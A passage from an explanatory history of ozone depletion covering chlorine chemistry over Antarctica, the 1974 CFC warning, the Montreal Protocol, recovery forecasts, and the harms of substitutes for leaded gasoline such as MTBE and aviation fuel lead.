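At an altitude of 30 km, a chlorine atom is about 1,000 times more likely to react with ozone than with methane (CH₄), but after enough turns of the cycle it reacts with methane and forms hydrogen chloride (HCl). Atmospheric chemists call hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂) reservoirs because they hold chlorine that can become reactive again. Hydroxyl frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, and sunlight splits chlorine nitrate. Over most of the world, these reservoirs hold most of the chlorine that CFCs have released into the ozone layer. The destruction ends when air from the stratosphere sinks back into the lower atmosphere, which takes several years on average, and rain washes the chlorine out.

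### The extra steps over Antarctica

The two-step cycle needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the lower stratosphere near the poles. Yet the worst ozone loss happens in that layer over Antarctica in spring, because reactions during the winter release chlorine from its reservoir compounds.

Each winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, isolates the air over Antarctica. In the continuous darkness the air cools, and below about −78°C nitric acid and water condense into thin clouds. On the surface of the cloud particles, the two reservoirs react with each other:

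HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas (Cl₂) returns to the air, and the nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles, some of which grow heavy enough to fall out of the ozone layer. This leaves very little nitrogen dioxide in the air, so chlorine monoxide (ClO) cannot easily turn back into chlorine nitrate.

When the sun returns, even weak light splits the chlorine gas into atoms, which attack ozone and become chlorine monoxide. There is now so much chlorine monoxide that its molecules react with one another:

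ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + light → Cl + Cl + O₂

2 × (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂)

The cycle's net reaction is 2 O₃ → 3 O₂, and no free oxygen atoms take part. A similar cycle pairs chlorine with bromine, which destroys about 60 times as much ozone per atom as chlorine does. According to NOAA, these cycles together can remove 2 to 3% of the ozone a day. At 3% a day, half of it is gone in 23 days. The low spring sun is strong enough to drive the cycles but does not supply the short-wavelength ultraviolet needed to make new ozone. The loss stops when the air warms, the clouds evaporate and the chlorine returns to its reservoir compounds.

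The size of the ozone hole therefore depends on both the weather and the amount of chlorine. The Arctic stratosphere is usually warmer than the Antarctic, with average winter minimums near −80°C compared with −92°C, and in some years it never gets cold enough for polar stratospheric clouds to form. The large hole of 2026 formed inside an unusually strong and lasting vortex, but more ozone remained in it than in the worst years of the early 2000s, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat.

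### Lovelock's measurements

James Lovelock had invented a detector that is very sensitive to molecules that capture electrons, such as CFCs. He attached it to a gas chromatograph, which separates a mixture of gases into its components, and found CFC-11 in the air near his home in western Ireland every time he measured. In 1971 he took the apparatus on a research ship from England to Antarctica, and every air sample from the voyage contained CFC-11.

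CFC-11 has no known natural source, and the air contained roughly as much of it as factories had ever made. Lovelock was not alarmed because, according to Porter's *Chlorine* (1996), such an inert gas seemed harmless to him.

Rowland heard about the measurements in January 1972, at a Florida workshop for chemists and meteorologists, according to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Research Profile* of him. He had spent his career studying radioactive substances, funded by the US Atomic Energy Commission. In 1973 he asked the commission to let him study what eventually happens to CFC-11, and it agreed as long as he took part of the money from his radioactivity research. Mario Molina, who had just joined his group at the University of California, Irvine, chose the problem from several that Rowland offered. Neither man had much experience with atmospheric chemistry. They submitted their paper to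 *Nature* in January 1974, and it appeared in June.

### The argument of 1974

Molina and Rowland compared how much of each gas was in the air with how much industry had made. World production in 1972 was about 0.3 million tons of CFC-11 and 0.5 million tons of CFC-12, and the air held about five years' worth at that rate. So little of the total output was missing from the air that the lifetimes had to be more than 10 years for CFC-11 and more than 30 for CFC-12, whatever process removed them.

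Molina and Rowland then considered what might remove CFCs from the air. Visible light, rain and hydroxyl radicals could not. The few seawater measurements showed the ocean's surface in balance with the air, so there was no sign that the ocean was absorbing much. Rapid removal by living things seemed unlikely, since organisms had hardly encountered these compounds before. That left ultraviolet light in the stratosphere. They measured how strongly the gases absorb it and used the results in a simple model of air mixing vertically, which gave lifetimes of 40 to 150 years.

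With lifetimes that long, the gases would accumulate until sunlight destroyed as much each year as people released. The amount in the air would then equal yearly emissions multiplied by the lifetime. The air already held five years' worth of emissions, so even if emissions stayed constant, the amount would eventually grow tenfold with a lifetime of 50 years and thirtyfold with one of 150 years. American production had been growing by almost 9% a year.

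Once the gases reached that balance, the stratosphere would receive all the chlorine in each year's production. Molina and Rowland estimated this at about 50 million chlorine atoms a second above every square centimeter of ground. Over the same area, natural sources supply between 25 and 150 million molecules a second of nitric oxide, which many atmospheric chemists already thought controlled the ozone layer. Other researchers had estimated that a fleet of high-flying aircraft adding another 50 million would cut ozone by 6%. Chlorine monoxide reacts with oxygen atoms six times as fast as nitrogen dioxide does. Molina and Rowland did not quantify the ozone loss, but these figures suggested it would not be small.

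Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had already found the two-step chlorine cycle in 1973, while thinking about volcanoes and the planned space shuttle's exhaust. Molina and Rowland identified a much larger source of chlorine. They also pointed out that the gas takes time to rise, so any damage would keep growing for a while after people cut emissions.

In 1975 two teams tested the argument by sending evacuated containers up on balloons to collect air from the stratosphere. The amount of CFC-11 fell with height just as the pair had calculated. This showed that ultraviolet light was destroying the gas where they expected, though not that ozone was declining. Another concern was that an undiscovered process in the lower atmosphere might be removing CFCs, which would make their lifetimes shorter than calculated. By 1995 scientists had compared total releases with the amount still in the air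 and obtained lifetimes of 50 years for CFC-11 and 102 for CFC-12, well inside the calculated ranges.

Molina and Rowland considered only reactions between gases, and said that essentially nothing was known about how chlorine reacts on particles in the stratosphere. They therefore did not predict the ozone hole, which depends on such reactions.

### How long the gas remains

Sunlight destroys roughly the same fraction of a CFC each year, about 1/52 of the CFC-11 and 1/102 of the CFC-12. If all emissions stopped, the share left after *t* years would be:

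share left = e^(−t ÷ lifetime)

For CFC-11 after 50 years this is e^(−50/52), or 38%. For CFC-12 it is e^(−50/102), or 61%.

| Years after emissions stop | CFC-11 left | CFC-12 left |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 62% | 78% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 15% | 38% |
| 200 | 2% | 14% |

These lifetimes are estimates. A team that combined seven atmospheric models with measurements calculated a lifetime of 49 years for CFC-11, according to Space Daily's *Ozone depleting chemicals may spend less time in the atmosphere*. At that lifetime, 36% of the gas would remain after 50 years instead of 38%.

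A bigger difficulty is that emissions did not stop all at once. Some production continued after the richer countries ended theirs, and old refrigerators and insulating foam still leak CFCs. By the formula, if emissions had stopped after 1993, CFC-11 would have fallen 40% by 2020 and CFC-12 would have fallen 23%. By NOAA's figures, they actually fell 16% and 2.8%.

### What chemists could have foreseen in 1930

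Some of the facts behind the 1974 argument had been published when CFC-12 went on sale or were published soon after, but others were not established for another forty years.

| Fact needed | When chemists had it |
|---|---|
| CFC-12 reacts with almost nothing at ground level | 1930 |
| Sunlight makes and removes ozone in the stratosphere | 1930 |
| Chlorine makes ozone decompose in light | By 1934 |
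| Chlorine and ozone react by way of ClO | Direct observation of ClO around 1950 |
| Traces of a catalyst can control the ozone layer | 1970–71 |
| CFCs have spread through the whole lower atmosphere | 1971 |
| How fast ClO reacts with oxygen atoms | Early 1970s |

As early as 1934, the Cambridge chemists Ronald Norrish and G. H. J. Neville published a study of how ozone decomposes when chlorine is present and absorbs light. Chemists also knew about chain reactions, in which one event sets off many others. In a mixture of chlorine and hydrogen, a single photon can lead to the breakup of as many as a million chlorine molecules.

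By the mid-1930s, a chemist could have reasoned that a gas too stable to break down near the ground would eventually rise, that strong ultraviolet light would free its chlorine, and that chlorine destroys ozone. Nobody seems to have put these facts together. A chemist who did could not have told whether the effect mattered, because in 1934 no one knew how fast the reactions ran, how quickly air mixes upward, or how much gas people would release.

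Around 1950 Porter and his colleagues at Cambridge fired a bright flash of light into a mixture of chlorine and oxygen and recorded the spectrum of chlorine monoxide (ClO) for the first time. They worked out several of its reactions, including the pairing of two ClO molecules that later proved important over Antarctica. Chapman's explanation of ozone was already twenty years old, but photochemists kept studying chlorine monoxide through the 1960s without connecting it with the ozone layer, because they knew of no source of chlorine in the stratosphere.

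Porter concludes that no one can blame the industrial chemists, who "did all reasonable testing that was expected of them". This is fair to Midgley's group, but less convincing for the companies that sold CFCs in the 1950s and 1960s. They were expected to test for flammability and toxicity, but by then spray cans were releasing much of the gas soon after sale, and the companies could easily have asked where it went. Molina and Rowland answered that question within months, mostly from published measurements, although the answer would have been much less precise before 1970.

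Carbon tetrachloride was already adding chlorine to the stratosphere. American industry had used this chemical, the raw material for CFC-12, as a solvent since 1914, and it lasts about 30 years in the air. Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026), in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, estimate that it supplied about 69% of the human contribution to ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine in the upper stratosphere in 1950. Using 16 runs of a climate model, they found that satellites like today's could have detected the damage as early as 1957, in the upper stratosphere over the tropics. Ground stations at the time mainly measured the total ozone overhead, and natural variation in that total was at least twice as large as the loss.

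## From the first warning about ozone to its slow recovery

Molina and Rowland's paper of June 1974 attracted little attention until September, when they told reporters at an American Chemical Society meeting that the world should stop releasing CFCs. Spray cans were the obvious place to start because they accounted for more than half of CFC emissions, and most of the products in them could be packaged another way.

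### The spray-can ban

The producers answered, correctly, that the theory was untested. In 1974 nobody had measured CFCs or chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere, and nobody had seen ozone decline. Industry spokesmen suggested that some unknown process might remove the gases. They also pointed out that volcanoes and sea salt put far more chlorine into the air, although rain washes nearly all of that out before it reaches the ozone layer. Richard Scorer, a British meteorologist whom the industry sent on an American lecture tour in 1975, argued that the atmosphere was too robust for spray cans to damage it.

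DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told Congress in 1974 that it would stop making them if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. It repeated the promise in full-page newspaper advertisements in 1975. Kehoe had made almost the same promise about leaded gasoline fifty years earlier, and DuPont's had the same weakness, because the company itself would decide when the evidence was good enough. But the CFC producers did not control the research as the lead industry had. Government agencies paid for much of it, and university teams tested the theory quickly. Balloon flights found CFCs in the stratosphere in 1975 and chlorine monoxide there in 1976.

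The US government banned CFCs in nonessential spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. Many Americans had already switched to pump sprays and roll-on deodorants, and the manufacturer S. C. Johnson had dropped CFCs from its products. Replacing CFCs in spray cans cost manufacturers little, because propane and butane also work as propellants and are cheaper. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, and governments did not restrict those uses. World production of the two main CFCs fell until the early 1980s, then climbed almost back to its 1974 peak by 1987.

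### Estimates that rose and fell

The US National Academy of Sciences published four estimates of how much of its ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions stayed constant.

| Year | Eventual loss | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% | Chlorine nitrate locks up more chlorine than chemists had assumed |
| 1979 | About 16% | A new measurement implies more hydroxyl, which frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride |
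| 1982 | 5 to 9% | Other new measurements imply less hydroxyl |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% | Further revisions, with gains in ozone lower down offsetting losses higher up |

The estimates depended on rate constants, the numbers that describe how fast each reaction runs. A model of the stratosphere needed more than a hundred of them, and chemists had measured some only indirectly. The largest jump came from one reaction:

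HO₂ + NO → OH + NO₂

In 1977 a direct measurement showed that this reaction was many times faster than chemists had thought, and the extra hydroxyl (OH) more than doubled the predicted ozone loss.

Opponents of regulation saw the falling estimates of the early 1980s as a reason to wait. The US Environmental Protection Agency had proposed a cap on CFC production in 1980, but the Reagan administration let the proposal lapse, and DuPont wound down its search for substitutes. Yet all four estimates predicted a loss, and although the total predicted in 1984 was small, the predicted loss near 40 km was large. The models also included only reactions between gases, a more serious fault that revising the rate constants could not fix. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on ozone research but did not limit CFCs.

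### The discovery at Halley Bay

Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that a large part of the ozone over their station at Halley Bay disappeared every spring. Scientists there had measured ozone since the late 1950s with a Dobson spectrophotometer, a ground instrument designed in the 1920s. It compares the intensity of two ultraviolet wavelengths in sunlight. Ozone absorbs one much more strongly than the other, so scientists can calculate from their relative intensity how much ozone the light has passed through. They give the result in Dobson units, and 100 units correspond to a layer of pure ozone one millimeter thick at ground level.

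Shanklin had been plotting the station's figures for an open day, expecting to show that ozone had not changed. Instead, the October average had fallen from about 300 units in the early 1970s to about 200 in 1984. Farman at first suspected the aging instrument, but a replacement gave the same low readings. Another British station farther north showed a smaller drop. The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi had already presented low readings from the Syowa station at a conference in 1984, but he had only one year's measurements and few people noticed.

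The British team blamed chlorine from CFCs and plotted rising CFC levels alongside falling ozone. They were right about the chlorine, but the gas-phase reactions they proposed could not destroy ozone that fast. No model had predicted a loss close to one third.

### The flagged satellite readings

The American satellite Nimbus 7 had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978. NASA's software marked any total below 180 units as suspect, because nobody had ever recorded one that low. The computers kept these readings, contrary to the popular story that they threw them away because the programmers had thought such low values impossible.

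In July 1984 the NASA team noticed a cluster of flagged readings over Antarctica from the previous October. They compared these with measurements from the American station at the South Pole, which were about 300 units. The station's figures later turned out to be wrong, but at the time they gave the team good reason to doubt the satellite. By the time Farman's paper appeared, the team had worked out that the low readings were real and had submitted a summary to a conference. Their maps, published in 1986, showed that the loss covered the whole continent.

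Marking strange satellite readings as possible errors delayed the discovery, but it was reasonable. A satellite produces too many readings for anyone to check each one, and most strange values are errors. The British scientists had fewer readings, but theirs covered 27 years at one place, so they knew what ozone levels were normal for October.

### The flights of 1987 and the Montreal Protocol

By 1986 scientists had three explanations for the hole. Some thought that air low in ozone was rising from below and pushing richer air aside. Others blamed nitrogen oxides, which form in larger amounts when the sun is active. Susan Solomon, Rolando Garcia, Rowland and Donald Wuebbles proposed that reactions on the particles of polar clouds were releasing chlorine from the less reactive compounds that held it.

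In 1986 Solomon led an expedition to Antarctica that found a great deal of reactive chlorine and very little nitrogen dioxide, which counted against the second explanation. In August and September 1987 NASA flew two aircraft from Punta Arenas in southern Chile into the polar vortex. One was an ER-2, a converted spy plane that could reach the ozone layer. Its measurements showed that air in the vortex had been sinking, not rising, which ruled out the first explanation.

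The ER-2 also carried an instrument for measuring chlorine monoxide, built by James Anderson of Harvard. In late August the plane flew through air with more than 100 times the normal amount, but most of the ozone there was still intact. By mid-September the same region had lost much of its ozone, and ozone dropped wherever chlorine monoxide rose, even in small patches along the flight path. The order mattered because weather could have produced air with both high chlorine and low ozone, but here the high chlorine came first and the ozone disappeared over the following weeks.

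The best known of these flights took place on 16 September 1987, the same day that 24 countries and the European Community signed the treaty in Montreal to limit CFCs. The negotiators had deliberately left the ozone hole out of their calculations because nobody had yet explained it. They acted on the older prediction of a gradual worldwide loss of ozone, for which measurements were still ambiguous.

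The first version of the treaty froze consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by a fifth from 1993 and by half from 1998. That would not have stopped CFC-12 from accumulating. In the late 1980s the air held roughly 20 years' worth of CFC-12 emissions, and sunlight destroys about 1/102 of the gas each year:

yearly removal = 20 ÷ 102 ≈ 0.2 of a year's emissions

Emissions had to fall by about 80% just to keep the amount of CFCs in the air steady. The treaty required governments to review the science at least every four years and let them tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 moved the date for richer countries to 1996. Developing countries got an extra ten years and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change. Governments renewed the fund in November 2026 with $695 million for the next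 three years, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

*Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone, ultraviolet radiation* (Neale, Hylander and colleagues, 2025) reviews simulations of a world in which CFC emissions kept growing. In these simulations, the tropics lose much of their ozone by 2100. Because CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, the extra emissions warm the world by a further 2.3 °C over the century, with up to 12 °C in parts of the Arctic. Each simulation uses a single model and assumes that, without the Montreal Protocol, nobody would have cut emissions even after the ozone hole was discovered, which is unlikely.

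### Why the producers came to support limits

The American CFC industry changed its position a year before the Montreal Protocol. In September 1986 its lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, said it would accept an international limit on growth, and DuPont soon backed one too. The ozone hole had alarmed the public, but nobody had yet shown that chlorine caused it, so the science alone does not explain the timing.

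American producers' fear of being regulated alone probably mattered more. The Natural Resources Defense Council, whose lawsuit had forced the government to act on leaded gasoline, had also sued over CFCs, and the Environmental Protection Agency was under a court-approved timetable to decide on new rules. After the spray-can ban of 1978, American producers had lost sales while European producers kept theirs, but a treaty would bind both.

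DuPont also had less to lose than its size suggests. It made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only about 2% of its revenue. Its chemists knew of possible substitutes that would cost several times as much. No customer would pay for them while CFCs were cheap, but a limit on CFCs would create a market. European producers suspected that DuPont already had a substitute ready and was using the treaty to beat them. DuPont probably didn't have one ready, because in 1986 it expected to need about five more years, but it did have good reason to think it would compete well.

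DuPont's support for a limit still fell far short of its 1974 promise. In February 1988 three US senators reminded the company of that promise. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel reported that ozone over the northern middle latitudes had fallen by 1.7 to 3% since 1969. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The evidence clearly persuaded the company in the end, but a treaty already in place would have halved its CFC business.

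### How early the damage could have been detected

Guan and colleagues estimate that ozone damage would first have been detectable in 1957 if satellite records had begun in 1950. That is 17 years before the theory was published in 1974 and 28 years before the Halley Bay paper of 1985.

They needed a way to separate human influence from natural variation. Their 16 model runs all have the same history of emissions, volcanic eruptions and sunlight, but they start from slightly different conditions, so each develops its own weather. Averaging them cancels most of the weather and leaves the effect of the outside influences. Subtracting that average from a single run leaves only the weather. The test is then:

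signal-to-noise ratio = trend in the average of the runs ÷ spread of the weather-only trends

The spread is a standard deviation. A ratio above 1.96 means weather alone would produce a trend that large less than 5% of the time. Guan and colleagues counted depletion as detectable from the first year the ratio rose above 1.96 and stayed there until 2000.

Doubling the length of an ozone record lets scientists detect a trend about a third as large. Suppose that ozone varies at random by 0.5% from year to year. Over 7 years, the spread in the measured trend is about 0.09% a year, so only a trend of more than 0.19% a year would stand out. Over 14 years, the spread falls to 0.03% a year, and a trend of 0.07% a year is enough.

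| Part of the stratosphere | Year the damage becomes detectable |
|---|---|
| Upper, over the tropics | 1957 |
| Upper, worldwide | 1959 |
| All heights, northern middle latitudes | 1963 |
| Middle, worldwide | 1968 |
| Lower, worldwide | 1976 |

The upper stratosphere here is the region from about 36 to 48 km. A small decline in ozone stood out over the tropics because ozone varied so little there, although it was falling faster elsewhere. Lower down, where most of the ozone is, winds and volcanic eruptions change the amount much more, which hid the loss in the total overhead. The observers at Halley Bay began work almost exactly when the damage became detectable, but their instrument could not have shown it.

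By 1950 the air held 30 to 40 molecules of carbon tetrachloride per trillion, compared with fewer than 10 of all the CFCs combined. Carbon tetrachloride still supplied about 56% of the human contribution in 1960. If the air held more CFC-12 in 1951 than modelers assume, as old solar records from Jungfraujoch indicate, the CFCs' share was larger, but that would make detection easier. Regulators long overlooked carbon tetrachloride. The spray-can bans did not cover it, and governments did not add it to the Montreal Protocol's controls until they amended the treaty in 1990.

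The date of 1957 relies on hindsight. The sun's 11-year cycle also changes ozone, and the researchers removed its effect using data that run to 1990. Nobody in 1957 could have done that, or known that the ratio would stay above the threshold for another four decades. Without that correction, the earliest date is 1963, which is probably a fairer estimate for someone working at the time. Even then, a scientist who saw the decline would have had to guess its cause, since the catalytic chlorine cycle was still unknown.

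Both the signal and the noise also come from a model. Its natural variation closely matched satellite measurements of the upper stratosphere from 2005 to 2014, but that record is too short to test variation over 15 years. A second set of 19 runs from nine other models gave similar patterns, but those runs begin in 1960, so they don't cover the 1950s. The size of the result is more reassuring. For the upper stratosphere worldwide, the signal-to-noise ratio for 1950 to 1964 is about 11, so real natural variation would have to be more than five times what the model produces to hide the trend.

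Guan and colleagues say that nobody can know whether earlier evidence would have changed what people did. There is some reason for optimism, since Americans gave up most CFC sprays in the 1970s because of a theory. But a small ozone loss at an altitude of 40 km, with no effect yet on the ultraviolet light reaching the ground, would have been much easier to dismiss than the ozone hole.

### The illicit CFC-11

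By 2010 every country had agreed to stop making CFCs for ordinary uses. The amount of CFC-11 in the air should then have fallen faster each year as old foam and machines leaked less. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that the decline had instead slowed by about half after 2012. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tons, or a quarter, and the excess was in the Northern Hemisphere. They concluded that someone was probably making the gas again.

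Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then visited or called Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 another team traced the emissions using wind records and air measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan. Eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, accounted for 40 to 60% or more of the global increase. China raided factories and tightened its controls, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

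The treaty relies mainly on countries to report their own production, so it took air sampling to expose the cheating. The sampling stations cover only part of the world, and nobody has located the source of the rest of the increase. In November 2026 governments discussed adding stations in regions that have few, especially the Global South, but the Ozone Secretariat reports that they could not agree on how host countries would run them.

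### The small hole of 2025 and the large hole of 2026

Taken alone, the last two Antarctic springs would suggest opposite conclusions about recovery. WMO (2026), a bulletin from the UN's weather agency, ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons on 29 September, compared with an average peak of 50.1 million tons from 1990 to 2010. A weak polar vortex that August had kept the air warmer than usual.

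The 2026 vortex was so strong partly because the large-scale waves that normally rise from the lower atmosphere and disturb it were weak in August and September. According to NOAA, the hole averaged 25 million square kilometers between 7 September and 13 October, the seventh largest in 48 years. On 17 October the ozone above the South Pole fell to 105 units, about a third of the normal thickness.

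The 2026 ozone hole reached 27.1 million square kilometers at its largest, about 90% of the record set in 2000. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that it would have been about 3.5 million square kilometers larger if ozone-depleting substances had still been at their 2000 levels. That would have made it 30.6 million, slightly above the record. The weather in 2026 was therefore about as favorable to an ozone hole as any yet observed, and the hole set no record because there was less chlorine in the atmosphere.

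In Kovac's *The hole in the ozone layer is healing* (2026), Suzanne Paulson of the University of California, Los Angeles, says that the hole has stopped getting worse but that "we haven't really seen major improvements". She is right that its size alone shows little so far, because the weather changes it so much from year to year. Other measurements give better evidence of recovery. Ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. In the upper stratosphere, where the damage was first detectable, Guan and colleagues find a clear recovery in satellite data from 2005 to 2019, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10. In the middle stratosphere the recovery just misses the usual 95% standard, and in the lower stratosphere they find no significant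 worldwide recovery yet.

### The expected date of recovery

Scientists usually define recovery as a return of ozone to its 1980 level. The UN's 2022 assessment projected that ozone would reach that level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries kept to their policies.

A second forecast is for the amount of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, weighted by how much ozone they destroy. In 2006 the assessment forecast that this measure would return to its 1980 level in 2049. By 2022 the forecast had moved to 2066, which is coincidentally also the forecast year for Antarctic ozone. Over most of the world, ozone can recover before the chlorine is gone because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone.

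Megan Lickley of Georgetown University and her colleagues traced the 17-year delay to several causes, according to the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery*. Part of the delay reflects only better knowledge, since scientists now estimate that some of the gases last longer and have a better idea of how much ozone they destroy. The rest comes from unexpected emissions. Old equipment and foam held more CFC-11 than earlier inventories showed, and legal feedstock production leaked more than the treaty's designers had assumed. Illicit production played only a minor part.

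The dates are due for revision. The next assessment already has an executive summary, and the full report will follow at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Later assessments may have less data, because the satellites that measure ozone at each height are aging and Guan and colleagues warn of a coming gap in the record. Without those measurements, scientists would have to rely more on the total amount of ozone overhead, which did not show the damage in the 1950s.

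## Harms from the replacements

Refiners who gave up lead still had to keep gasoline from knocking, and refrigerator makers still needed a fluid to carry heat. Several of the substitutes they chose also caused harm. Specialists in chemical safety use the term "regrettable substitution" for replacing a harmful substance with one that proves harmful in another way. In most of these cases, somebody already knew of the new harm, but the people who made the switch judged it smaller than the old one or did not ask how large it would become.

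### What replaced lead in car fuel

| Substitute | Problem it solved | New harm | When people noticed | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aromatics, including benzene | Octane lost with lead | Leukemia | Before the switch | Roughly 140 American cases a year at most |
| MTBE | Lost octane, then carbon monoxide | Foul-tasting groundwater | 1986 | In 27% of shallow urban wells and springs tested in 1993–94 |
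| MMT | Lost octane, at tiny doses | Possible nerve damage from manganese | Before the switch | None shown at the doses in fuel |
| Ethanol | Groundwater damage from MTBE | Plowed grassland, fertilizer runoff | By 2008 | Disputed |

Aromatics are ring-shaped molecules such as benzene, toluene and xylene. They have high octane ratings, which means they resist knock well. Refiners make them by passing low-octane parts of crude oil over a hot platinum catalyst. As the use of lead declined, the aromatic share of American gasoline rose from about a fifth to about a third.

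Doctors had suspected since the 1920s that benzene causes leukemia, and studies of American factory workers confirmed it in the 1970s. Drivers and city residents breathe far less of it than those workers did. The EPA estimates that breathing 1 microgram per cubic metre for a lifetime causes between 2.2 and 7.8 extra cases of leukemia per million people. Suppose that all 250 million Americans of 1990 had breathed 5 micrograms, a high figure for the country as a whole:

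250 × 5 × 7.8 = 9,750 cases over a 70-year lifetime, or about 140 a year

The benzene in unleaded gasoline is only partly a harm from replacing lead, because leaded gasoline contained benzene too. Removing lead also let cars use catalytic converters, which burn most of the benzene in exhaust. Europe has capped benzene at 1% of gasoline since 2000, and American refiners have had to average 0.62% since 2011.

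### MTBE in groundwater

American refiners began adding methyl tert-butyl ether (MTBE) in 1979 to recover the octane they lost by cutting lead. They used much more after 1990, when Congress required gasoline in the smoggiest cities to contain 2% oxygen by weight so that it would burn more completely. MTBE is 18% oxygen by weight, so refiners could meet the rule with about 11% MTBE.

When underground tanks at filling stations leak, the pollution usually stays near the tank, because most gasoline ingredients barely dissolve in water and soil bacteria eat many of them. MTBE dissolves about 25 times as readily as benzene, hardly sticks to soil and breaks down slowly, so it travels with the groundwater ahead of the rest of the leak. It tastes and smells like turpentine, and some people notice it at 20 micrograms per litre. One litre of gasoline with 11% MTBE contains about 80 grams of it, enough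 to bring four million litres of water to that level.

In 1986 Peter Garrett and two colleagues, who had investigated leaks in Maine, described the problem and recommended that refiners abandon MTBE or stations store it in double-walled tanks. Congress passed the oxygen requirement four years later. In 1996 Santa Monica, California, had to shut wells that supplied about half of its water. The US Geological Survey's tests of 1993–94 were less alarming, with only about 3% of the urban wells and springs exceeding 20 micrograms per litre. California ordered a phaseout in 1999, Congress dropped the oxygen requirement in 2005, and refiners had almost stopped using MTBE by the end of 2006.

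Very high doses of MTBE cause tumors in laboratory animals, but nobody has shown that contaminated water made people ill. The damage was mostly lost wells and cleanup bills. MTBE is still the clearest example of a regrettable replacement for lead in gasoline, because published research had described the contamination before the law that greatly increased it.

### Manganese and the return of ethanol

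The Ethyl Corporation, which had sold tetraethyl lead, introduced a manganese additive called MMT in the 1950s. The United States limits manganese in gasoline to 1/32 of a gram per gallon; an average gallon in 1973 contained about 80 times as much lead. Manganese is an essential nutrient, but miners who inhaled large amounts of manganese dust developed tremors and stiffness resembling Parkinson's disease. Nobody knows whether breathing traces of it for decades has milder effects.

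The dispute over MMT repeated the 1925 argument over who had the burden of proof. The EPA refused to approve MMT in 1994 because its health effects were uncertain. The next year an appeals court ruled that, for this kind of approval, the law let the agency consider only whether an additive damaged emission controls. Canada banned imports of MMT in 1997. Ethyl claimed $251 million in damages under the North American trade agreement, and Canada lifted the ban in 1998 and paid the company about $13 million. Carmakers had meanwhile complained that manganese deposits fouled spark plugs and converters. Most refiners in richer countries stopped using MMT and, as with lead, the industry responded faster to damage to engine parts than to doubts about health.

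Ethanol replaced MTBE more than eighty years after Midgley drove to Indianapolis on an alcohol blend, and it now makes up about a tenth of American gasoline. Bacteria break ethanol down quickly in groundwater, but this uses up oxygen they need to break down benzene, so benzene from the same leak can travel farther.

Ethanol's larger effects are on farmland. American ethanol plants use about a third of the country's corn crop, although part of that grain comes back as animal feed. In 2008 Timothy Searchinger and colleagues argued that growing corn for fuel leads farmers elsewhere to clear new land, which releases carbon from soil and plants. Tyler Lark and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the American ethanol mandate had raised corn prices by about 30%, and that corn ethanol probably causes at least 24% more greenhouse warming than gasoline. The Department of Energy's Argonne laboratory estimates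 that it causes over 40% less than gasoline. The two sides disagree mainly about how much grassland farmers plowed because of the mandate and how much carbon that released.

### Lead in aviation fuel

Small piston-engine planes still burn leaded gasoline, usually a grade called 100LL, for "low lead". Its specification allows up to 2.12 grams of lead per gallon, about as much as American car gasoline contained in 1973. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026), about 175,000 active aircraft use some 180 million gallons a year. At the maximum lead content, that fuel would contain about 380 metric tons of lead, or 0.2% of the amount in American gasoline in 1973.

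Aircraft release much of this lead around airfields, many of them in residential areas. Researchers at Oregon State University and Portland State University measured lead in moss from trees at various distances from two airports near Portland (university summary carried by Environmental News Network as *Leaded Aviation Gas Drives Up Lead Levels Near Regional Airports*, 31 August 2026). *What Moss Taught Us About Air Quality Near Oregon Airports* reports that moss growing 0.5 to 0.7 km from the main runway at Hillsboro contained up to 7 times as much lead as moss elsewhere in Portland and 47 times as much as moss in the countryside. Lead remained above the city's usual level out to at least 1.2 km.

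The researchers identified the source from the lead's isotopes, atoms of different weights whose proportions vary from ore to ore. Moss near the runways had proportions close to those of aviation fuel. Farther away, the proportions shifted toward the city's background lead, most of which is left over from leaded car gasoline. Moss accumulates several years of fallout, but its lead content does not measure how much lead residents breathe or swallow. Hillsboro also ranked tenth among American airports for lead emissions in 2017, so most airfields are probably cleaner.

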